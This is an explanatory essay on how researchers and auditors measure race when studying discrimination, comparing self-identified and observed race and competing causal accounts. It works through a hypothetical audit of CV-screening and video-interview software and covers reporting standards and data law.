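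But together, such guesses can still reveal a real disparity. Dong and Wang use "imputation" for predictions used only to describe groups or audit a system. Discrimination against women often depends on whether someone is perceived as a woman, and a name or photograph can be good evidence of that. Imputation is much less suitable for studying discrimination against people who do not conform to gender norms, because it tends to misclassify them. Imputation also remains illegitimate, and Dong and Wang would accept it only if it brings a benefit that no reasonable alternative could, and if researchers define narrowly what they are estimating and report only group results.

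They say that race presents the same dilemma, but their argument does not cover it. The distinction between legitimacy and validity still applies to race. In the first lending example, the weighted gap was exactly right even though address alone could not determine any individual's race.

Dong and Wang's defence of validity transfers less easily to BISG. It relies mainly on estimating perceived gender, which other people's judgements help to create. BISG estimates which box a person would tick for race, and self-identification treats that person's own answer as decisive. BISG can be valid for finding out how people who identify as Black fare, but Dong and Wang's argument about perception gives no reason to use it to measure the race a lender perceived.

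Someone who believes that people have authority over their own race can object to any such inference because it classifies people without asking them, usually without their knowledge, and without letting them correct it. On this view, encryption and group averages protect people's privacy but still give them no say in how they are classified. Weighting by probability does not fully answer the objection either, since a system that counts a person as 83 per cent Black still uses a guess instead of that person's own answer.

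The strength of the objection depends partly on whether people's authority over their race works like their authority over their gender. Many people think that ancestry, or how others treat you, also helps determine your race, and Brazil's quota panels can overrule a candidate's declaration of their race. But someone who doesn't think people have complete authority over their race can still think it wrong for a company to guess it without asking.

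The objection is strongest when an organisation could ask people their race but chooses not to, or when it stores the guess and uses it to make decisions about the person. It is weaker when the law prevents a lender from asking, or when few people answer, because refusing to estimate could then leave discrimination undetected. Estimation can sometimes be avoided. Chen and colleagues note that American lenders are allowed to invite applicants to state their race if they use the answers only to check compliance. Xin and colleagues mention trusted third parties that could hold people's own answers and run the audit without showing those answers to the insurer.

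Wrong guesses are also more common for some groups than for others. In North Carolina, the method correctly labelled only 13 per cent of voters outside the four main groups and labelled 41 per cent of them White. Overriding these voters' answers is open to a statistical objection as well as an ethical one, because an audit that does so is unlikely to show how a system treats them.

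## Is race one variable measured with error, or several variables?

Xin and colleagues could call an estimate of race wrong because they compared it with the race voters had reported. When a woman identifies as Black and her employer records her as White, it is less clear that either record is wrong. Some researchers treat the two records as imperfect measurements of one variable, and others treat them as measurements of two different variables. A third group sees race as a relation between groups, and doubts that researchers can understand discrimination by treating race as an attribute of each person and imagining it changed.

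In Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, employers called back applicants with names like Emily Walsh about 3 percentage points more often than those with names like Lakisha Washington. These views differ on what the researchers varied and on whether the result shows discrimination because of race.

### One variable, measured with error

On the one-variable view, each person has a position in a society's racial order, and self-identification, observed race and skin tone all measure it imperfectly. Williams-Baron and Saperstein call this position a "racialized relational position" and cite Vincent's *Specifying Race* (2025) for the idea. They leave open whether the one-variable view is correct.

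If race is one variable measured with error, disagreements between measures are errors to reduce. Williams-Baron and Saperstein combined interviewers' records from up to 17 survey rounds so that one odd entry would matter less. But averaging cannot remove an error that recurs in every round. Adukia and colleagues address such an error. Among Americans with light brown skin, self-reported race varies with income and college completion, and racial gaps in wealth look larger when wealth influences racial labels. Adukia and colleagues adjust the gaps using smaller samples with data on skin tone or ancestry, which should work as long as wealth has not influenced those data too.

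In the résumé experiment, the name is a noisy signal of the applicant's position, and the result shows that employers respond to the position they infer from it. In Gaddis's surveys, people read names like Nia as Black only about 65 per cent as often as they do names like DaShawn. If a name matters only through the race it suggests, the penalty for Nia should be about 65 per cent of the penalty for DaShawn. A much smaller penalty for Nia would suggest that employers were also reacting to something else, such as the lower social class people associate with names like DaShawn.

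### A bundle of sticks

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue against looking for a single variable and treat race as a composite that researchers can separate into elements. The news site Vox, in a summary that Wasow (2015) quotes in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements.

Their proposal responds to a rule from the statistician Paul Holland, "no causation without manipulation", which means that a cause must be something an experimenter could in principle change. In the lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025), they list three problems with treating race as a cause:

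- Nobody can assign race to people at random.
- Almost everything else about a person, such as schooling and income, comes after their race and may result from it, so controlling for these things can remove part of the effect.
- Racial categories are unstable.

Studying one component of race at a time, such as a name, partly avoids the first two problems. An experimenter can change a name, and fewer of a person's characteristics result from their name than from their race as a whole. The best components to study can be changed but are closely tied to race. For example, about 90 per cent of Americans with the surname Washington are Black, while 98 per cent of those named Yoder are White.

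Sen and Wasow recommend two research designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the résumé experiment does. The other compares people within a racial group who differ in some changeable element of race. On their view, Bertrand and Mullainathan measured the effect of one element of race, the applicant's name, so their result does not show how the same employers would respond to an accent or darker skin.

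Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that the bundle cannot explain why the experiment used those names. Changing Emily to Anne also changes the applicant's name, but it would not test for racial discrimination. Changing Emily to Lakisha does, because employers treat Lakisha as evidence of race, so Weinberger regards the name as a proxy for race, not a part of it. This is a good objection to the bundle as an account of what race is, but a weaker one to the claim that self-identification and observed race are separate variables, because that claim does not depend on names being part of race.

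Sen and Wasow's metaphor does not determine which elements belong in the bundle, so it also leaves unclear how to treat class. If class is one of the sticks, an employer who assumes that Lakisha is poor is responding to an element of race. If class is separate, the same assumption is a confounder, meaning another influence that researchers could mistake for the effect of race.

Researchers sometimes try to hold such assumptions constant by giving more information. *Audit experiments of racial discrimination and the importance of symmetry in exposure* examines studies in which researchers email legislators under Black or White names and state that the sender supports the legislator's party, to separate racial discrimination from assumptions about how Black people vote. But every legislator can see the name, while only those who open the email learn the sender's party. The experiment therefore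 does not hold assumptions about party constant for legislators who delete the email because of the name.

### Race as a relation between groups

In a 2019 law review article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking about Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues against defining discrimination as the effect of changing only a person's race. Weinberger recounts one of the article's examples, an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and Non-Royals must step off the pavement when a Royal approaches. An anthropologist who measured only the effect of capes on walking would misunderstand the society. Non-Royals step aside because of the relation between the two groups, and the cape only shows who is a Royal.

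Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply this argument to studies of perceived race. Such studies try to estimate the average of:

Y(seen as Black, x) − Y(seen as White, x)

Y is the decision, such as whether an employer calls an applicant back, and x is everything about the case apart from race, so the researcher must decide what belongs in x. Studies have found that distinctively Black names lead people to make assumptions about criminal records as well as class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that such beliefs are often part of perceiving someone as Black, so a researcher cannot simply separate them from the perception of race.

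Suppose the callback gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1 when every résumé states that the applicant has no criminal record. If employers' suspicion about criminal records is separate from their perception of race, the effect of perceived race is 1 point. If the suspicion is part of that perception, the effect is 3 points, and the added statement removed some of what the researcher wanted to measure. Sending more résumés would make both figures more precise but wouldn't help the researcher decide which is right.

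A researcher might accept that the suspicion is part of perceiving race but still hold it constant, because they think employers may fairly consider criminal records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that many researchers make such judgements without admitting it. They demand that researchers state and defend both a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires. On their view, the résumé experiment can show discrimination, but only in combination with those theories.

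Hu makes a related argument about algorithms in *What Is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* A program that is not given people's race may still use something correlated with it, such as a postcode. Hu argues that measuring the causal effects of race cannot settle whether such a program decides on the basis of race, because the answer depends on what race is, including whether living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it means to belong to a racial group in a given society.

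### Can researchers change the signal without changing race?

Weinberger replies to Kohler-Hausmann that the Royals example allows a valid experiment. A researcher could give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick and see whether pedestrians step aside. This would show whether pedestrians treat the two groups differently, though it would not explain why Royals have power.

Weinberger calls this signal manipulation. A category C, such as race, affects a decision Y through a signal S, such as a name:

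C → S → Y

The experimenter changes S to the value it would probably have had if C had been different. Nobody can change whether a painting is authentic, but a dealer could measure how much buyers care about authenticity by listing an original as a forgery and seeing how far the bids fall. Similarly, changing the name on a résumé from Lakisha to Emily can show the effect of race on callbacks, although nobody's race has changed.

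The method works best when the decision-maker receives few signals. At an interview, a manager might reject a Black applicant for an "inappropriate" joke that would have seemed harmless from a White one. Actors could tell the same joke, but the manager might hear it differently depending on the actor's race. If researchers changed the joke to compensate, they would have to ask whether to change clothes, accent and posture too. Weinberger accepts that at some point, so many things would have to change that asking about the effect of race alone no longer makes sense.

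Weinberger also allows for a narrower idea of discrimination, in which an employer who rejects a White applicant after mistaking him for Black has not racially discriminated against him. California's law on police profiling conflicts with this idea. The idea is also hard to apply to the résumé experiment, because the applicants were invented and had no race for employers to perceive correctly. Weinberger replies that the experiment imitates ordinary hiring, where names are fairly reliable signals of race.

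Weinberger also defends causal tests on legal grounds. An American employer may usually reject someone out of dislike, but not because of race. A court could not tell these cases apart if it could not distinguish changing a person's race from changing everything about them. This is a strong argument against abandoning causal tests, though Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not ask for that. Weinberger concedes much of their point, accepting that the choice of which differences to hold constant depends partly on moral judgements and that signal manipulation offers no way to separate race from class.

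Another reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features, somewhat as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. A model can then treat race as a cause if researchers specify which features make it up. In the résumé case, one researcher might include only the name's racial meaning, and another might add the suspicion of a criminal record. They could reach different conclusions from the same data, but a critic would know which assumption to challenge.

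### Rose's race function

Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, tries to build the social construction of race into ordinary economics. The model uses a race function, r(X), to turn everything an observer notices about someone (X) into a perceived race, on a scale from "most White" to "most Black". Rose rejects the idea that race is a bundle of traits, because different observers can perceive different races from the same traits. A decision depends both on r(X) and directly on X, and discrimination is the part that depends on r(X).

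A characteristic such as a degree can affect a decision both directly and through perceived race, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Rose suggests looking for a racial instrument, something that changes perceived race but doesn't otherwise affect the decision. A name qualifies only if employers don't care about anything else it suggests. If they also respond to the social class it suggests, a résumé experiment that varies names would be invalid, unless class affects their decisions through perceived race.

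Researchers can also specify which factors ought to affect a decision. One study of the Florida Highway Patrol compared the penalties officers gave to drivers caught at the same speed. If a racial difference remains, calling it discrimination requires judging that the penalty should depend on speed, whatever the driver's attitude or car. Rose describes such judgements as normative, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to admit something similar.

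Rose illustrates the model with 1,905 young Americans recorded in a survey as Black or White. Interviewers had rated their skin color on a ten-point scale, and listeners had guessed their race from recordings of their speech. The controls in the table are age, sex, region, education and test scores.

| Difference between Black and White respondents | No controls | All controls | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
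| Wages (log points, each roughly 1 per cent) | 24.8 | 4.7 | 81 |
| Skin shade (points out of 10) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Listeners who thought the speaker was Black (percentage points) | 28.4 | 11.1 | 61 |

The controls make the people being compared more similar in skills, but also in how they sound. If speech alone determined perceived race, the right figure would be the wage gap per point of difference in listeners' guesses, which falls by only about half when the controls are added. If skin shade alone determined it, adjusting for the difference in perceived race would hardly matter, because the controls barely changed the difference in skin shade. How much of the gap the controls hide therefore depends on which cue employers use. Sant'Anna and colleagues' perception-normalised disparity applies the same idea to employers' own records of race.

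### What data could separate one variable from several?

Adding observed race to self-identification improved predictions in Williams-Baron and Saperstein's study. This result is compatible with race being either one variable measured with error or several variables. Two faulty thermometers usually predict whether water will freeze better than one does, even though both measure temperature.

A more useful comparison looks at people whose two records disagree, and calculates how far their outcomes lie between those of the two groups whose records agree:

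(result for people with conflicting records − result for people both records put outside the group) ÷ (result for people both records put inside the group − result for people both records put outside it)

In Telles and Lim's Brazilian survey, people who were White by both self-identification and interviewer classification earned 25 per cent more than people who were brown by both. Those who called themselves White but whom interviewers classified as brown earned 4 per cent more than the brown group, which puts them 16 per cent of the way from that group to the White group. If race is one variable, this means only that interviewers judged it more accurately than respondents did. But if errors in recording that variable are also unrelated to outcomes, the same people should be about 16 per cent of the way between the two groups on every other outcome, such as opinions about racial quotas. If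 their opinions instead matched those of other self-identified White people, a single variable could explain both results only if the errors were related to one of the outcomes.

Some evidence favours treating race as several variables. Gera and Pierson found that officers searched the same driver more often when they recorded the driver as Hispanic. If the changing labels were random errors in measuring a fixed racial position, they should not have predicted searches. The objections to that study also apply here, especially the possibility that a search influenced the label.

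In language models, Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same race often produced gaps in opposite directions. If the cues were only noisy signals of one variable, the noise would weaken a gap without reversing it, so the models were probably responding to more than a single perceived race. The other influences need not be racial, since dialect may also suggest informality.

In Wasow and Sen's slides, skin tone explains more economic variation than racial categories do in Haiti, while the categories matter more in Guatemala. The two measures might capture different things, or they might capture the same variable and racial category could still explain little in Haiti because most Haitians identify as Black.

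Williams-Baron and Saperstein say that a thorough test needs several measures of race, each taken at three or more points in time, and cite a 1970 article by the sociologist H. M. Blalock. Three points help to separate noise from real change. Suppose that two surveys rate how strongly observers see people as Black, and that the ratings correlate at 0.72. The ratings might be noisy, or observers might really have come to see some people differently. In a third survey, noise would be no worse than before, but real changes would have had more time to accumulate. Under a standard model:

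reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise. With three surveys, it can be estimated as the product of the correlations between neighbouring surveys, divided by the correlation between the first and third. If neighbouring surveys correlate at 0.72 and the first and third at 0.576, reliability is 0.72 × 0.72 ÷ 0.576 = 0.9, and much of the disagreement between surveys reflects real change. If the first and third also correlate at 0.72, reliability is 0.72 and noise explains all the disagreement. This calculation assumes that reliability stays constant and that errors in one survey are unrelated to errors in the next.

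Once researchers know the reliability of two measures, A and B, they can correct the correlation between them for noise:

corrected correlation = r(A, B) / √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two measures of race each have a reliability of 0.9, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.9 to 1, as it should if both capture one variable. The same correction raises a correlation of 0.63 only to 0.7, so measurement error cannot fully explain the difference between the measures. This correction suits numerical scales, but racial categories need a related model based on the probability of each recorded answer.

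Recurring errors can still make this test misleading. If a form has no Hispanic option, interviewers may record the same Dominican woman as "White" every year, and the repeated error will look like a reliable measurement. Sant'Anna and colleagues found a large recurring influence when they extended their analysis to about 45 million Brazilian workers. Differences in how workplaces classify people accounted for about a third of the variation in recorded race. Someone who holds the one-variable view could remove these differences as bias, but if workers' pay changes when a new employer classifies them differently, doing so would hide part of how race affects pay.

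The American survey data that Williams-Baron and Saperstein used cannot show whether race is one variable measured with error or several variables, because respondents reported their own race only twice. Even ideal data would not test the relational view, which is about both what researchers should count as discrimination and how many variables they need.

### Two conflicting race columns

In the earlier example, the system that flags people for investigation had a gap of 10 percentage points by observed race and 7.5 by self-identification. An auditor who believes in one underlying variable would try to estimate a single gap. If the errors in each column are unrelated to the flags, both columns understate that gap, so it is at least 10 points, and averaging the two to get 8.75 would be a mistake. To estimate it, the auditor needs to know how often each column is wrong, and might find out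 by measuring race again for a sample of people. Dropping everyone whose records disagree would be easier, but would exclude people like Raquel, whose treatment may differ from everyone else's.

If the columns measure different variables, there is no single gap to recover. The auditor would keep both columns and examine the people whose records conflict. In that example, the system flagged 30 per cent of people whom observers saw as members of the group but who did not identify as members, and 20 per cent of people who identified as members but whom observers did not see that way. The higher rate among the first set of people is a reason to look for information connected with appearance, such as photographs or earlier decisions by officials who had seen them.

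On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, neither column is enough to show whether the system discriminates. Suppose both gaps disappear after the auditor controls for previous arrests. If police had patrolled one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, its members would have more arrests for the same behaviour. An auditor looking only for a separate effect of race might still clear the system, but one who accepts the argument would have to defend arrests as a fair reason to flag people in that city before treating the adjusted gap of zero as evidence of equal treatment.

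## How should a study choose and report its measure?

An auditor who inherits two conflicting race columns has to work with whatever somebody else recorded. A study that collects its own data can choose a measure by answering four questions in order:

1. **What process might have caused the disparity?** "The software is biased" is too vague to test, but "the software marks people down for gaps in employment" is specific enough.
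2. **What can that process perceive or depend on?** A program that reads CVs has no access to anyone's face.
3. **Which dimension of race matches it?**
4. **How did the race column come about?** The answer should cover who assigned each person's race, when, and what they knew.

Williams-Baron and Saperstein recommend a similar order. They add that researchers who lack a suitable measure should say so and draw narrower conclusions. For example, a company that has only surname-based estimates of race can learn little from them about how its software responds to faces.

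### An audit of a hiring tool

Suppose a company uses software that screens CVs and then scores video interviews with the people it shortlists. An auditor starts by listing processes that could disadvantage Black applicants.

| Suspected process | What it depends on | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The screener penalises gaps in employment | Work history | Self-identified race |
| The screener reacts to names | The race a name suggests | Perceived race, from raters who see only the name |
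| Shortlisted people skip the interview because they expect unfair treatment | How they think others see them | Reflected race |
| The video scorer copies recruiters' past reactions to candidates | Appearance and speech | Observed race, from raters who watch the same videos |
| The video scorer handles dark or underexposed faces badly | Light reaching the camera | Skin tone |

The auditor asks all 2,500 applicants to state their race on a form that recruiters cannot see, and 2,000 answer. To keep the example simple, 1,600 of them identify as White and 400 as Black. The software shortlists 800 of the White applicants (50 per cent) and 160 of the Black applicants (40 per cent), a gap of 10 percentage points.

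Nobody has seen the applicants at this stage, so self-identified race is the right measure of whom the screening affects. To look for a cause, the auditor runs the same CVs again with the names changed, and the shortlisting rate moves by only one point. When the auditor runs them without the penalty for employment gaps, the difference in shortlisting rates between racial groups narrows from 10 points to 4. The penalty therefore accounts for much more of the difference than the names do.

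All 960 shortlisted people take the video interview and agree to let raters watch it. Five raters watch the first minute of each video without seeing the person's name, form or score, and the auditor uses the majority's judgement.

| Identifies as | Raters see as | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 120 | 36 | 30 |
| Black | White | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| White | Black | 20 | 6 | 30 |
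| White | White | 780 | 390 | 50 |

The gap is 20 points by observed race and 14.5 points by self-identified race. The auditor suspected a reaction to appearance or speech, so the 20-point gap is the relevant one, but it does not show which of the two matters. To find out, the auditor could score the videos again without the picture, then with the picture but a neutral voice reading the same words. If the gap disappears without the picture, skin tone ratings would help show whether poor exposure causes the gap.

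The evidence that observed race matters more than self-identified race comes from only the 60 people whose observed and self-identified race differ. With 40 candidates, a pass rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

For the process as a whole, the auditor has to return to self-identified race, the only measure that covers both stages. Of the 400 Black applicants, 56 passed both stages (14 per cent), compared with 396 of the 1,600 White applicants (about 25 per cent). Dividing the 42 successful candidates whom raters saw as Black by the 400 applicants who identified as Black would be a mistake. The result, 10.5 per cent, is not the success rate of any group, because the two counts use different measures of race.

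### Choosing and describing the categories

Many studies do not report how they measured race. In *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues report that the vast majority of the population health studies they reviewed did not explain this clearly. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* found that 69 of 178 studies gave no method. The omission was most common in studies of whether pollution harms some groups more than others (62 of 107). Many studies in the review took race from medical records, where a receptionist may have guessed it.

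The US National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) sets out what researchers should report. Its recommendations cover medical algorithms as well as clinical studies, and most would suit a hiring audit. Researchers should state

- which categories they used, and why
- whether people identified themselves or someone else assigned their race
- when they collected the data
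- whether they merged any groups or estimated any missing answers, and how
- what bias these choices may have introduced.

For the video interviews, this would mean reporting how many people declined to answer the form, who the five raters were, what they saw and heard, and how often they disagreed.

The National Academies also advise researchers not to rely only on self-identification in the federal categories, to use several measures where they can, and to give a scientific reason if they use only one. A study can report its participants in the federal categories and analyse them in different ones. Some researchers believe that a funder who wants participants counted in the federal categories also wants the analysis done that way, which the National Academies call a misconception.

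The choice of categories can matter as much as the choice of dimension. In Williams-Baron and Saperstein's wage models, reporting Puerto Rican origin was associated with wages about 12 per cent higher for women and about 10 per cent lower for men. A single "Hispanic" category, or an analysis that pooled women and men, would have hidden these associations.

People who choose more than one race are especially hard to classify. The National Academies cite a study of men living with HIV in which the way researchers classified multiracial men determined whether the Black–White difference in experiences of stigma was statistically significant. The Academies advise against making people pick a single "best" race, and prefer methods that preserve people's own answers, such as counting each person in every group they chose. Williams-Baron and Saperstein found that some version of this counting method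 fitted the data better than a "two or more races" category in all ten of their comparisons. Its drawback is that the groups overlap, so readers cannot see how people who are both Black and White fared unless the researchers analyze them separately.

### Analysing two measures together

In *Making the Most of Multiple Measures*, Saperstein, Kizer and Penner (2016) present four ways to analyse two dimensions of race in one study and apply them to a national survey of young Americans. The approaches range from testing specific hypotheses, for researchers who can say in advance which dimension should matter, to open-ended description, for those who cannot.

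The first design puts both measures into one model to test whether each is related to the outcome when the other stays the same. In the hiring example, this would attribute all 20 points to observed race and none to identity. *The relationship between socially-assigned ethnicity, health and experience of racial discrimination* used this design for Māori in New Zealand. Once the model included how people said others classified them, it made no difference to their health whether they identified as Māori alone or as both Māori and European. The study also included an interaction term, which tests whether the effect of one measure depends on the other. It did for experiences of discrimination, but not for health.

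When two measures mostly agree, a model struggles to separate them. The variance inflation factor shows how much precision this costs:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts. For the 960 candidates it is about 0.59, so the variance inflation factor (VIF) is 2.4. The margin of error for each measure's effect is therefore about 1.55 times as large as it would be if the measures were unrelated (1.55 is the square root of 2.4).

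A second design makes a separate group for each combination of answers, as in the table of interview results. This helps when researchers expect people with conflicting records to have distinctive experiences. The National Academies describe a study by Penner and Saperstein of young adults who had never been arrested. People whom interviewers saw as Black had nearly three times the odds of a later arrest, even if they did not identify as Black. Identifying as Black made no detectable difference among people whom interviewers did not see as Black. But some groups in this design are tiny. In *Socially-Assigned Race, Healthcare Discrimination and Preventive Healthcare Services*, only 929 of 33,679 people belonged to a minority but thought others saw them as White.

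The third design avoids tiny groups by recording only whether the two measures match. *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* did this for 23,010 people in American prisons, 30 per cent of whom thought others would describe their race differently from how they described it themselves. The design suits research on the stress of being misread, but it is a poor test for discrimination because it ignores the direction of the mismatch. Among the interview candidates, the pass rate was 47 per cent for those whose records matched and 43 per cent for those whose records did not, so an auditor who used only this comparison would find a four-point gap and miss the 20-point one.

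### What better measurement costs

Small groups pose the hardest statistical problem. The National Academies tell researchers not to merge groups only to gain statistical power, and not to draw conclusions about a leftover "Other" category. They suggest recruiting extra people from small groups, but an auditor cannot recruit extra job applicants. The auditor may be able to learn about Native American applicants only by combining data from several years, or from several employers that use the same software. If the combined data still include only a handful of these applicants, publishing their results could reveal what happened to a particular person.

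Collecting race data also has downsides for the people described. In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) compare three ways to do it. Asking people gives them the most control, but many do not answer. Paying raters fills the gaps, but it is expensive for large datasets and gives people no say in their label. Statistical estimates are cheap, but carry some of the greatest risks to accuracy and privacy. Andrus and Villeneuve describe raters' labels as much less accurate than people's own answers. This comparison applies when the aim is to record identity. They accept that a small, carefully labelled set can be useful where discrimination is likely to depend on how others see people.

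Many people would dislike having strangers judge their race from a video, and some raters would dislike doing it. Asking permission first, keeping the labels from the employer and deleting them after the audit would reduce the harm, but people could still object. The auditor could instead ask candidates how they think others see them. The National Academies regard this as a possible substitute when outside classification is impractical, though candidates may be wrong. Each extra question takes time and may discourage people from answering, so it makes sense to ask only a random sample if that would be large enough.

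### What the law allows

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Andrus and Villeneuve say it effectively limits collection to cases of meaningful consent. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. A developer may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. The developer must limit access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

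The exception allows this use but does not require it, and it does not specify whether race should be self-identified or observed. The 2024 text covers the developer of a hiring tool but not an employer who only uses it. The European Commission proposed widening the exception in November 2025, so an employer should check the wording in force. The Act also bans AI systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as their face. Labelling lawfully acquired datasets is exempt from this ban, but human raters are the safer choice for the video audit.

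Unlike most other lenders in the United States, mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race. Regulation C, the federal rule on mortgage reporting, requires them to ask applicants first. If someone who applies in person declines to answer, the lender must record their race based on appearance or surname and note that it did so. Mortgage data therefore mix self-identified and observed race, but an auditor can use the notes to separate them.

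The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission prefers self-identified race for workforce reports, but these reports cover only employees and omit rejected applicants. An employer that wants to audit its hiring software needs a separate, voluntary form for applicants.

### Stopping analysts from picking the answer they want

A company that wanted its video software to look fairer could report the gap of 14.5 points, and a critic could report the gap of 20. More options make this easier. Williams-Baron and Saperstein's data allowed 29 specifications of race. If an analyst ran 29 independent tests where no real gap existed, the chance that at least one would reach the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance is:

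1 − 0.95²⁹ ≈ 0.77

Different versions of race overlap, so the true risk would be lower than 77 per cent, but it would still be above 5.

Preregistration, or publishing the plan before seeing the results, removes much of this freedom. The hiring auditor would specify self-identified race for the screening stage and observed race for the videos, along with the number of raters, how to settle their disagreements and which groups to merge. Preregistration does not make a badly chosen measure suitable, and it is less convincing when analysts have already explored the data.

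A study can instead report results for every reasonable measure, which statisticians call multiverse analysis. This works well for choices that don't change the question, such as whether three or four of the five raters must agree before someone counts as Black. If the gap stays near 20 points under both rules, the choice of rule hardly matters. But multiverse analysis does not justify averaging the gaps of 14.5 and 20 points, because they answer different questions.

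The auditor can combine the two safeguards by committing in advance to a main measure for each stage and publishing the results for the other measures beside it. Williams-Baron and Saperstein add that nobody should choose a measure for the number of statistically significant results it produces. If the raters disagree so often that the auditor has to change the plan, the published audit should report the results under both the original plan and the new one.
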